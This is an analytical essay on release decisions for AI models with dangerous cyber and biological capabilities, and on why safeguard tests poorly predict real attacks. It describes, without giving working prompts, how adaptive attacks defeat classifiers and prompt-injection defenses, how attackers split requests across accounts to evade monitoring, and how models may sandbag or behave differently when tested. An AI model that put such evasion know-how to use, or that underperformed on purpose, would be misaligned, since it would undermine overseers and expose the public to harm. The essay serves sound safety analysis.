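# Deciding whether to release a dangerous AI capability when its safeguards cannot be measured in advance

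## The release decision and what is unknown when it is made

Some AI models can help a person break into a computer network or work toward a biological weapon. A company that has trained such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep users from getting dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, checking identities or banning accounts. The company tests these measures before release, but with limited testers and time. It doesn't know how many people will attack the model after release, or how skilled and patient they will be. The company therefore has to decide before anyone can know how well the safeguards work.

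Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was in this position in June 2026. Its newest model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Red teams, meaning people or programs engaged to defeat safeguards and report how, had spent thousands of hours on the model, including testers from the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a safeguarded model to answer nearly any forbidden request in a domain, Quartz reported. A program that paid outsiders for successful attacks had also produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro.

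Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone until July 1.

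These decisions have deadlines. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that early in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, learned from a Slack message that senior safety staff thought the company's next model could, without the right safeguards, help create bioweapons. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing to release their own. Companies differ in who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

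### How one request passes through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, to write code that exploits an unpatched flaw in a water utility's control software. Developers arrange their layers of safeguards differently, but the request typically follows this path.

The developer can look first at the account, since it may have verified who the user is or already marked the account as suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable refusal boundary. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a stricter setting, under which the model refuses most "dual-use" requests, which are useful to both defenders and attackers.

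The request then goes to a classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks or flags what looks dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older, weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this range of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. Some of the routine debugging that programmers do now triggers the classifiers.

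If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it. Refusal training rewards a model for turning down dangerous requests, including disguised ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, describes this training as the first line of defense, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, so developers of frontier models now routinely add separate classifiers.

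If the model begins to answer, more classifiers check the answer as it is generated. Some analyze the text, and others analyze the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. In OpenAI's system, a suspicious pattern pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to show it to the user.

All of that happens while the user waits. Offline monitoring happens afterwards, when software and staff search stored conversations for patterns that no single request reveals, such as an attack split into innocent-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. VKTR reported that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models. The findings can lead to a ban. But monitoring mostly detects and escalates, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, and it lowers risk only if it reliably triggers action in time.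 If a ban comes a week after an attacker has copied the code, it blocks further requests, but the attacker still has the code.

The final layer is patching. When somebody reports a way past the classifier, the developer retrains it to catch that technique. Amazon reported one such technique, and Anthropic's patch blocks it in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique.

Stacking safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each stop nine dangerous requests in ten and their failures are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both. If the same trick defeats both, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

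### The options

Whoever decides on release has at least six options. One of them is general release, which comes in two forms, one far harder to reverse than the other.

| Option | Who can use the dangerous capability | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| General release, hosted | Any user whose request the safeguards let through | Access, at once, but not the answers users have already saved |
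| General release, open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's files | Almost nothing, since copies stay in circulation |
| Release with the capability blocked | Nobody, unless a jailbreak succeeds | Access, and the width of the block in either direction |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Each user's access, but not what they have already produced |
| Internal use only | Employees, and anyone who steals the model | The restriction, at any time |
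| Delay | Nobody outside the company, for now | The delay, but not the lost time |
| Cancellation | Nobody | The decision, as long as the company keeps the files |

Developers combine these options. Fable 5 was released with the capability blocked. The same underlying model, with fewer safeguards and under the name Mythos 5, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. In September 2026, Google opened its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

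Developers can also delay a release. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed one by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a more capable model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that the company limited employees' use of a model and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies think some models may be too powerful ever to release.

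Keeping a model inside the company also carries risk. Employees can misuse it, thieves can steal it, and the model can take harmful actions on its own. For this reason, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of model, regardless of release plans.

A company can loosen a restriction at any time, but tightening one limits only what users can get from the model afterwards, because they keep any exploits they have already saved.

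### Three unknowns

**Does the model have the capability?** Developers judge this against capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In August 2026 it slowed work on a coming model because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After many evaluations over the next few weeks, it concluded that the model had. Biological capability is harder to establish because evaluators will not build a weapon to check whether a model's answers work. The nonprofit SecureBio gave one of the same model's answers full marks on a biosecurity test, but its expert reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

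A model's raw ability matters less for release than its uplift, which is the increase in expected harm it causes compared with a world in which it is not available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been valuable to attackers. The same ability is worth nothing to them today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

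**Do the safeguards hold?** Safeguard efficacy is how far safeguards reduce harm from the people who will actually attack them. Test scores can be a misleading measure of it for several reasons. One is the pace of change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), models and their deployment change so fast that it is difficult to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work.

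Safeguards can also hold to different degrees. Anthropic distinguishes among minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones. It classified the Amazon finding as minor. The difference is large in biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. One harmful answer would help such an attacker only a little, while a universal jailbreak could help throughout the project.

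No laboratory test can show how many people will try to evade the safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* assumes that this number will grow during deployment and that new methods will appear as it does. OpenAI's account of its biological threat models lists several kinds of attacker (lone individuals, non-state groups, state programs, insiders, autonomous agents) but gives no number for any of them. Yet the number can outweigh every other factor. If safeguards stop 99 in 100 serious attackers, an average of one will succeed when a hundred try, and a hundred will succeed when ten thousand try.

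OpenAI writes a separate report for each of the first two questions, but none for the third. When it updated its framework, OpenAI explained that a Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report covers the protections.

### Risk and uncertainty

An insurer can price a fire policy from records of thousands of similar houses, without knowing which ones will burn this year. A developer releasing a new model has no comparable records. The economist Frank Knight built a theory of business profit on this difference. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known", either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for the rest. He thought uncertainty usually arises because a situation is so close to unique that there is no group of instances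 to count.

Safeguard efficacy fits the second description well. Each release brings a new model, altered classifiers and attackers who have learned from the previous release. The developer's own work also changes efficacy, so it is not a fixed quantity. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because whether people can misuse a model depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

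Although the developer cannot measure the safeguards' efficacy before release, it has evidence that bounds it loosely. Suppose, as an invented example, that testers spend 1,000 hours on a model and find no universal jailbreak, and assume that they would find them at a steady average rate. If finding one took 50 hours on average, they should have found about twenty, and the chance of finding none would be around two in a billion, so the test rules that possibility out. If finding one took 5,000 hours on average, they would find none about 82% of the time (e^−0.2), so the result is hardly any evidence against that possibility. Equally skilled outsiders who put in 50,000 hours between them after release should then expect to find ten. The clean test result is therefore strong evidence against very weak safeguards but almost no evidence against moderately strong ones that a large crowd would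 still break.

Knight wrote that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct when only a single case is at issue, a caveat that people who borrow the distinction tend to omit. People turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it. A release committee has to do the same, and its decision implies an estimate even if it refuses to make one. Knight also allowed that a person's judgments show some regularity when grouped, "though within narrow limits", so a company's record over many releases is somewhat informative. But he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, since those cannot be treated as one bet among many. A release that could contribute to mass casualties seems very similar to those decisions.

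### Two errors

The decider can err by releasing a capability that should have been withheld, or by withholding one that should have been released. Whether a decision was an error depends on the facts, including those that emerge later, and not on how careful the decider was or how good the evidence was at the time.

The harm from a wrong release falls largely on outsiders who never used the model, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems go down or people exposed to a pathogen. The harm from wrongly holding back is easier to overlook. OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenders often need to build a working demonstration of a flaw to learn whether it is serious. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its default safeguards, compared with 92% for the version for approved defenders. Holding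 back the whole model does more harm still, because everyone also loses its uses in medicine, engineering and ordinary programming.

Both errors are hard to detect. Attackers have reason to conceal where their help came from, and an unfixed flaw that a withheld model would have caught looks like any other unfixed flaw. Even when a bypass is known, people may disagree about which error was made. Anthropic later tested the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that many weaker models could also identify them, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing, and shutting Fable 5 down for almost three weeks was the second error. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The officials who acted on June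 12 did not have the results of the two-week review that followed.

A developer that wants to account for both errors can make the decision in steps. It first finds out why safeguard tests poorly predict real attacks. Before seeing any results, it decides what happens if they are inconclusive and who has to prove what, ideally through a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It then has red teams and bounty hunters attack the safeguards, and estimates risk from the effort they needed. It uses that estimate to choose among the options in the table. If it opens access, it does so in stages, and it monitors incidents for reasons to widen or withdraw access. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a documented case to compare with these steps.

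## Why safeguard tests do not predict performance against real attackers

Developers often test a safeguard by running a fixed set of dangerous requests through it and counting how many it catches. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. Experts validated the test set, which combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigations team and synthetic examples. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

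Those percentages describe how the system handled requests that OpenAI chose. After release, attackers choose the requests, can rephrase any that fail, and may need only one version to work.

### What a score of 99% is worth

Suppose a classifier blocks 990 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a fixed test set. An attacker who sends one similar request has a 1% chance of getting it through. An attacker who makes 100 independent tries, each with the same 1% chance, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100).

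| Tries | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the tries are independent. If they aren't, the result can be too high or too low. Suppose the classifier always blocks 99 kinds of request and always passes one other kind. It would also score 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind. But an attacker who needs the unprotected kind would succeed on the first try, and any other attacker would fail all hundred tries. If attackers' needs are spread evenly over the kinds, 1% of attackers succeed however often they try, and the figure of 63% is far too high.

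An estimate that assumes every try has the same chance of success is too low if attackers learn from their failures. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every try, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 99.8%.

If a developer also bans accounts after ten blocked requests, an attacker has roughly a 10% chance of success per account and has to get a new account to keep trying. Nobody can work out from the 99% block rate how many tries an attacker will get or how much they will learn from each failure. The rate would also be the same whether the ten requests that got through were harmless or the worst in the set.

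### Attackers adapt after the developer has finished

A developer must choose a defense before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Fixed test sets usually consist of attacks that worked on older systems. People who build a new defense know those attacks and often train against them, so a good score is unsurprising.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses using attacks tuned to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

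Attacks on one defense, which trained a model on examples of known attacks, succeeded 2% of the time in a standard test and 96% of the time when they were adapted to the defense. For two other defenses, which relied on carefully arranged instructions to the model, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four detectors that work much like the classifiers developers place around their models, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. However, the attackers could read the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial product would not normally show.

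Hiding how a defense works helped only somewhat. One of the 12 defenses depended on a check that attackers were not supposed to know about. The automated attack beat it 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with the full description.

The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios, the participants together defeated every defense, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A developer that tests only with automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that people will find.

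These success rates do not estimate how often attacks would succeed against a commercial product. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They mostly tested defenses one at a time, without account bans or staff reviewing suspicious users. They also consider detectors worth having because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers. The gap between 2% and 96% for the same defense still matters for a release decision, because a developer that had only the 2% result would have had no warning that the rate could reach 96%.

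Patching can produce a similarly misleading number. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Using the best jailbreak from that search, the model completed 83% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with its safeguards off. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, none. But the 0%, like Anthropic's figure for its patch of the Amazon technique, covers only that one jailbreak. AISI tested the same safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to its findings. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

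AISI's testers had information that real attackers lack. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they could see the classifiers' verdicts during testing. Real attackers have to infer all this from which requests go through, but they have months to do it.

### Many attackers, and one success that everyone can use

Besides AISI, four private organizations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for a little over a month. After release, anyone with an account could attack the safeguards. Most users are much less skilled than a professional red team, and AISI thinks a novice would take far longer than its own experts to develop a strong attack. But a developer's exposure depends heavily on the best or luckiest attackers, and a larger group will include more of them.

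Suppose, as an invented example, that one serious attacker in 1,000 would find a universal jailbreak, and that red teamers are no more skilled than other attackers. A red team of 20 would have a 2% chance of finding one. A group of 5,000 attackers would have a 99.3% chance, and on average about five of them would succeed. Real red teamers are more skilled than the average attacker, which narrows the gap. But they often have similar training and try similar things, so 20 of them may try fewer distinct attacks than 20 strangers would.

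The example so far assumes that attackers work alone, so only the five who succeed can get dangerous help. If one of them posts a working method, all 5,000 can use it until the developer blocks it. Universal jailbreaks suit this kind of reuse particularly well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which an expert needed only ten minutes to defeat a leading model's protections against biological misuse, because a method that was already public still worked. That method may have taken a great deal of skill to develop, but people without that skill could use it once it was public.

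Sharing attack methods publicly also helps the developer, who can read the posts and patch a hosted model for all its users at once. Methods that people trade privately are harder for the developer to find.

Even a perfect measurement of the average attacker's chance of success would not be enough to predict harm. The developer would also need to know how quickly attack methods spread and how quickly its staff find and block them, which a test on a fixed set of prompts does not measure.

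### Requests that the test set leaves out

Some requests help an attacker without looking dangerous. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of phishing emails. Such an email may only remind somebody of a deadline and ask them to open a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model writing the email never receives. The essay makes a similar point about biology, where most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask concern ordinary laboratory work. A test set of obviously dangerous prompts contains none of these requests, so a safeguard can score perfectly on the set and let all of them through.

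The essay concludes that red teaming cannot establish whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes". That seems right, but a developer deciding on release needs to know how much help attackers would get and how hard they would have to work for it. Developers have started to block some requests that look ordinary. GPT-5.6's safeguards limit the help most users can get with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. Legitimate researchers also need this help, and OpenAI offers approved organizations a less restricted version.

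Test sets can miss plainly malicious requests too. Even within categories that developers defend, AISI found some that models answered directly, with no jailbreak.

A developer could try to fix the sampling problem by testing on real conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI checked the method by using it to estimate GPT-5.5's known violation rates on that model's own traffic, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.2.

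Using earlier conversations works fairly well for forecasting ordinary use but is much less useful for forecasting attacks, because the conversations predate the new safeguards and nobody in them was trying to get around those safeguards. OpenAI also used conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to opt out.

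Tests usually grade a single request or conversation, but a serious project may need hundreds of answers over several months. Offline monitoring is meant to catch such projects, and OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds. If the threshold were five flagged requests, an account that made thirty would be reviewed after the fifth. If ten accounts made three each, none would be reviewed unless the developer realized that the accounts belonged together. A classifier's score on individual requests can be the same in both cases.

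Linking users is harder when another company builds a product on the model and many people use it through that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

An account's history can also make detection easier. AI Snake Oil points out that someone reviewing hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a filter that judges each query as it arrives. A developer that reviews accounts well may therefore be safer than its classifier scores suggest. To find out, it would need to test the review process itself, using simulated attackers who work over weeks and across accounts.

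### When the model can recognize a test

Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, as AISI notes from existing research. If a model refuses more readily when a conversation looks like a test, its measured refusal rate will be too high. This could easily happen with blunt prompts from a standard list, which don't look much like real conversations. The measured rate might also be too low, if a model treats an obviously staged scenario as harmless and answers where it would otherwise refuse.

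Tests of dangerous capabilities can also mislead, because models can deliberately underperform on them. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when instructed to, but as of December 2025 it had not detected any model doing so without being told to during testing. If one did, its developer might conclude that the model was too weak to need strong safeguards.

This mainly affects the model's own refusals. A separate classifier that reads only the text of a request gives the same text the same result in a test and in real use. More realistic tests should also reduce the problem. When OpenAI simulated coding sessions to study GPT-5.6's misbehavior, it checked their realism by showing the model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. The model mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

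The evidence on test recognition is weaker than the evidence on adaptive attackers. It shows that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, but not how much this changes how often they refuse dangerous requests. A developer can reasonably discount a very good refusal score for this reason, but can't tell by how much.

### How much effort it takes to break the safeguards

A more informative test gives skilled people time to attack a system and records how long they take to succeed. AISI has tested the leading companies' models this way and found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its December 2025 report. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

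The effort behind them varied greatly, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The earlier one took the ten minutes mentioned above to jailbreak. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required the testers to invent a new method. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of this progress.

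Later results come from cybersecurity, where protections had lagged behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

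| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes, using a public method |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biology | Over 7 hours, using a new method |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round |

The table's results do not form a single trend, because the domains differ and the testers' access may differ too. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, yet AISI still often needed only hours to get past them, perhaps partly because its testers had an inside view of them. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have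 made progress. If the team has improved, an attack that takes it seven hours now would indicate a stronger defense than one that took it seven hours a year earlier.

A good test result in one domain also doesn't show that safeguards will hold in another. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. He attributes the difference to how much work the company put into each. Making models more capable doesn't seem to be enough to make them resistant to attack. AISI found that, across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

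Expert hours could also stop being a good measure of difficulty. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace skilled labor with computing time, a defense that used to take a day of expert work to break may become much easier to break.

Safeguard tests are more informative when they compare systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reported attacking four leading models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A developer learns something important if its model breaks for $300 and its competitors' models do not, however many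 attackers there turn out to be. Similarly, OpenAI reports from its own tests and outside red teaming that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this comparison is more informative than either model's score alone.

But AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI had worked to fix those jailbreaks before release and FAR.AI's testers may not have had the same access as AISI. The leaderboard supports the conclusion that GPT-5.6 was harder to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not that a well-resourced attacker would fail.

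## Setting the default and the burden of proof

A developer can choose a default before testing begins, which is what it will do if the test results are inconclusive. If the default is to release the capability, anyone who wants to prevent that has to find evidence of danger, while a default of withholding it means somebody has to show that the safeguards are good enough before it is released. Safeguard tests usually leave a lot of doubt, so developers will often end up following the default.

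Developers are better off choosing the default early, because the people who interpret the results have a stake in them. When a launch is days away and competitors are about to release, a team can easily persuade itself that an ambiguous result is a good one.

### The precautionary principle

In 1992, governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference on the environment. Under its Principle 15, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak form of the precautionary principle, because a government can still decline to act if a measure costs too much. Applied to AI, it would mean that a developer can't skip a cheap classifier merely because nobody has proved that the model could help build a weapon, but it wouldn't settle whether to release the model.

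The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote this rule into the Wingspread Statement of 1998. On the strictest reading, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe, however much people lose by waiting.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator that approves medicines slowly protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Banning a pesticide can let malaria spread. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and the risks of a new technology tend to be more vivid than the risks of going without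 it. The same problem arises with a model that finds software flaws, since both attackers and defenders could use it.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replied that the objection works only against a principle whose details are left unspecified. A usable version states how strong the evidence of harm must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which involves two tests. The consistency test rules out a precaution if the rule that recommends it would also forbid it at the same levels of evidence and harm. The efficiency test requires the decider to choose the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

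Suppose a developer withholds a capability from the public if evaluators cannot rule out that it would help a novice kill thousands of people. To use the same reasoning against withholding, someone would need comparable grounds to think that withholding would kill thousands. That is hard to argue for step-by-step help with producing a pathogen, because few people need such help and the developer can vet those who do, so the rule clearly favors withholding it from the public.

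In cybersecurity it is much easier to argue that withholding could also cause serious harm. If the rule covers any capability that might contribute to serious damage, it could forbid both release and withholding, as Sunstein warned. The developer would then have to raise the rule's harm threshold or find another precaution, such as giving the capability to defenders first.

Steel's reply seems to rebut the charge that precaution is always incoherent. But the principle doesn't set the levels of evidence and harm, so somebody still has to choose them. Sunstein also accepted a narrower kind of precaution for catastrophes, including some use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

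### A precautionary default at work

Anthropic applied a default of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had run under the baseline, ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold, as Anthropic explained when it announced the decision.

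Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks for real weapons work, and some outside red teamers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it had not determined that Opus 4 required it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed the model was below the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

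This precaution had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic expected the new classifiers to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests, and it wanted practice running them before it had to. The precaution would easily pass Steel's consistency test, because a narrow filter on weapons questions has no plausible way of causing a disaster itself.

But the default settled only the doubt about capability. Once Anthropic had decided that ASL-3 should apply, it still had to decide whether its safeguards met the standard, which required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get seriously helpful information. According to a footnote, the standard does not specify the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access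 or a pass mark, because a principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how well the company monitors users and how fast it responds to jailbreaks.

Anthropic's bounty program and other red-teaming had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. The company said that it had found fixes for them, that it expected people to discover more, and that its implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". It still said it believed the safeguards were robust enough, and released the model.

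Anthropic therefore treated its two doubts differently, as it had to. If it had refused to release Opus 4 until it could rule out that the safeguards would fail, it could never have released the model, because nobody can rule out a jailbreak that hasn't been found yet. A developer has to say how much proof is enough for its safeguards.

### Who must show what, to what standard, and to whom

Setting a burden of proof means deciding who has to prove something, what they have to prove, how strong their evidence must be, and who judges whether they have succeeded.

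Changing who carries the burden of proof can reverse a decision without any new evidence. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a model and find no universal jailbreak, and the release committee considers this inconclusive. The model is released if the safety team has to show that the safeguards will fail, but withheld if the product team has to show that they will hold, because neither team can prove its case.

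The claim to be shown matters just as much. "The classifier blocks 99% of our test set", "a skilled attacker would need weeks" and "release will add little to the expected number of deaths" are very different claims. A developer can easily drift toward the claim it knows how to measure, usually the one about the test set. The baseline for comparison can vary too. The ASL-3 red-teaming criterion was whether information from the model would greatly increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Under that wording, a developer's burden becomes easier to meet whenever a competitor releases something equally dangerous.

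Developers have usually judged for themselves whether the burden of proof was met. In the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic wrote the standard, gathered most of the evidence and decided that the evidence met it. A company can do this honestly and still be too lenient, because it profits from the release.

### Why the standard should rise with the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner wrote that this "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Somebody testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than somebody testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis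 inductive risk.

In simple decision theory, how confident a developer must be in its safeguards before release depends on how harmful each possible error is. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards are inadequate, *R* the harm from releasing when they are inadequate, and *W* the harm from withholding when they are adequate. Releasing has the lower expected harm if *pR* < (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently if *p* < *W*/(*W* + *R*). If both errors are equally harmful, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident in its safeguards. If a wrong release is 99 times as harmful as wrongly withholding, the developer needs to be more than 99% confident.

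An invented example shows how this affects the amount of testing. Suppose the safeguards are either weak, so that testers need 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, or strong, so that they need 50,000. The developer initially thinks the two are equally likely, and its testers find no universal jailbreak.

| A wrong release is this many times as bad as wrongly holding back | Confidence needed | Hours of testing with no jailbreak found |
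|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 9 | 90% | About 1,100 |
| 99 | 99% | About 2,300 |
| 999 | 99.9% | About 3,500 |

In this example, each roughly tenfold rise in the stakes adds only about 1,200 hours of testing, which a large company could easily pay for. Real cases are harder because the table's figures hold only if the testers are as good as the attackers and no third possibility exists. If there is a 5% chance that attackers will use a kind of attack the testers never think of, more hours from the same testers won't get the developer to 99% confidence. The developer would need different evidence, such as results from new testers, or a plan that limits the damage when the safeguards fail.

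Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to the earlier steps of research, where scientists choose methods and interpret what they see. Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumor counts because some slides were borderline. Classing a borderline slide as cancerous rather than benign raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a danger.

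Red-team graders make similar choices. If a jailbroken model gives a mostly correct answer about a pathogen but leaves out a step, they must decide whether to count it as a failure of the safeguards. The summary that executives see depends on many such choices. A developer that takes Douglas's argument seriously would therefore also set the rules for grading borderline answers in advance, and make them stricter for the worst harms.

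Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This division of labor is attractive for a company whose evaluators advise its executives. Rudner had already answered that scientists who settle on a probability still accept the claim that the evidence supports that number. His answer is especially convincing for safeguards, because nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate the number.

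### The drug approval comparison

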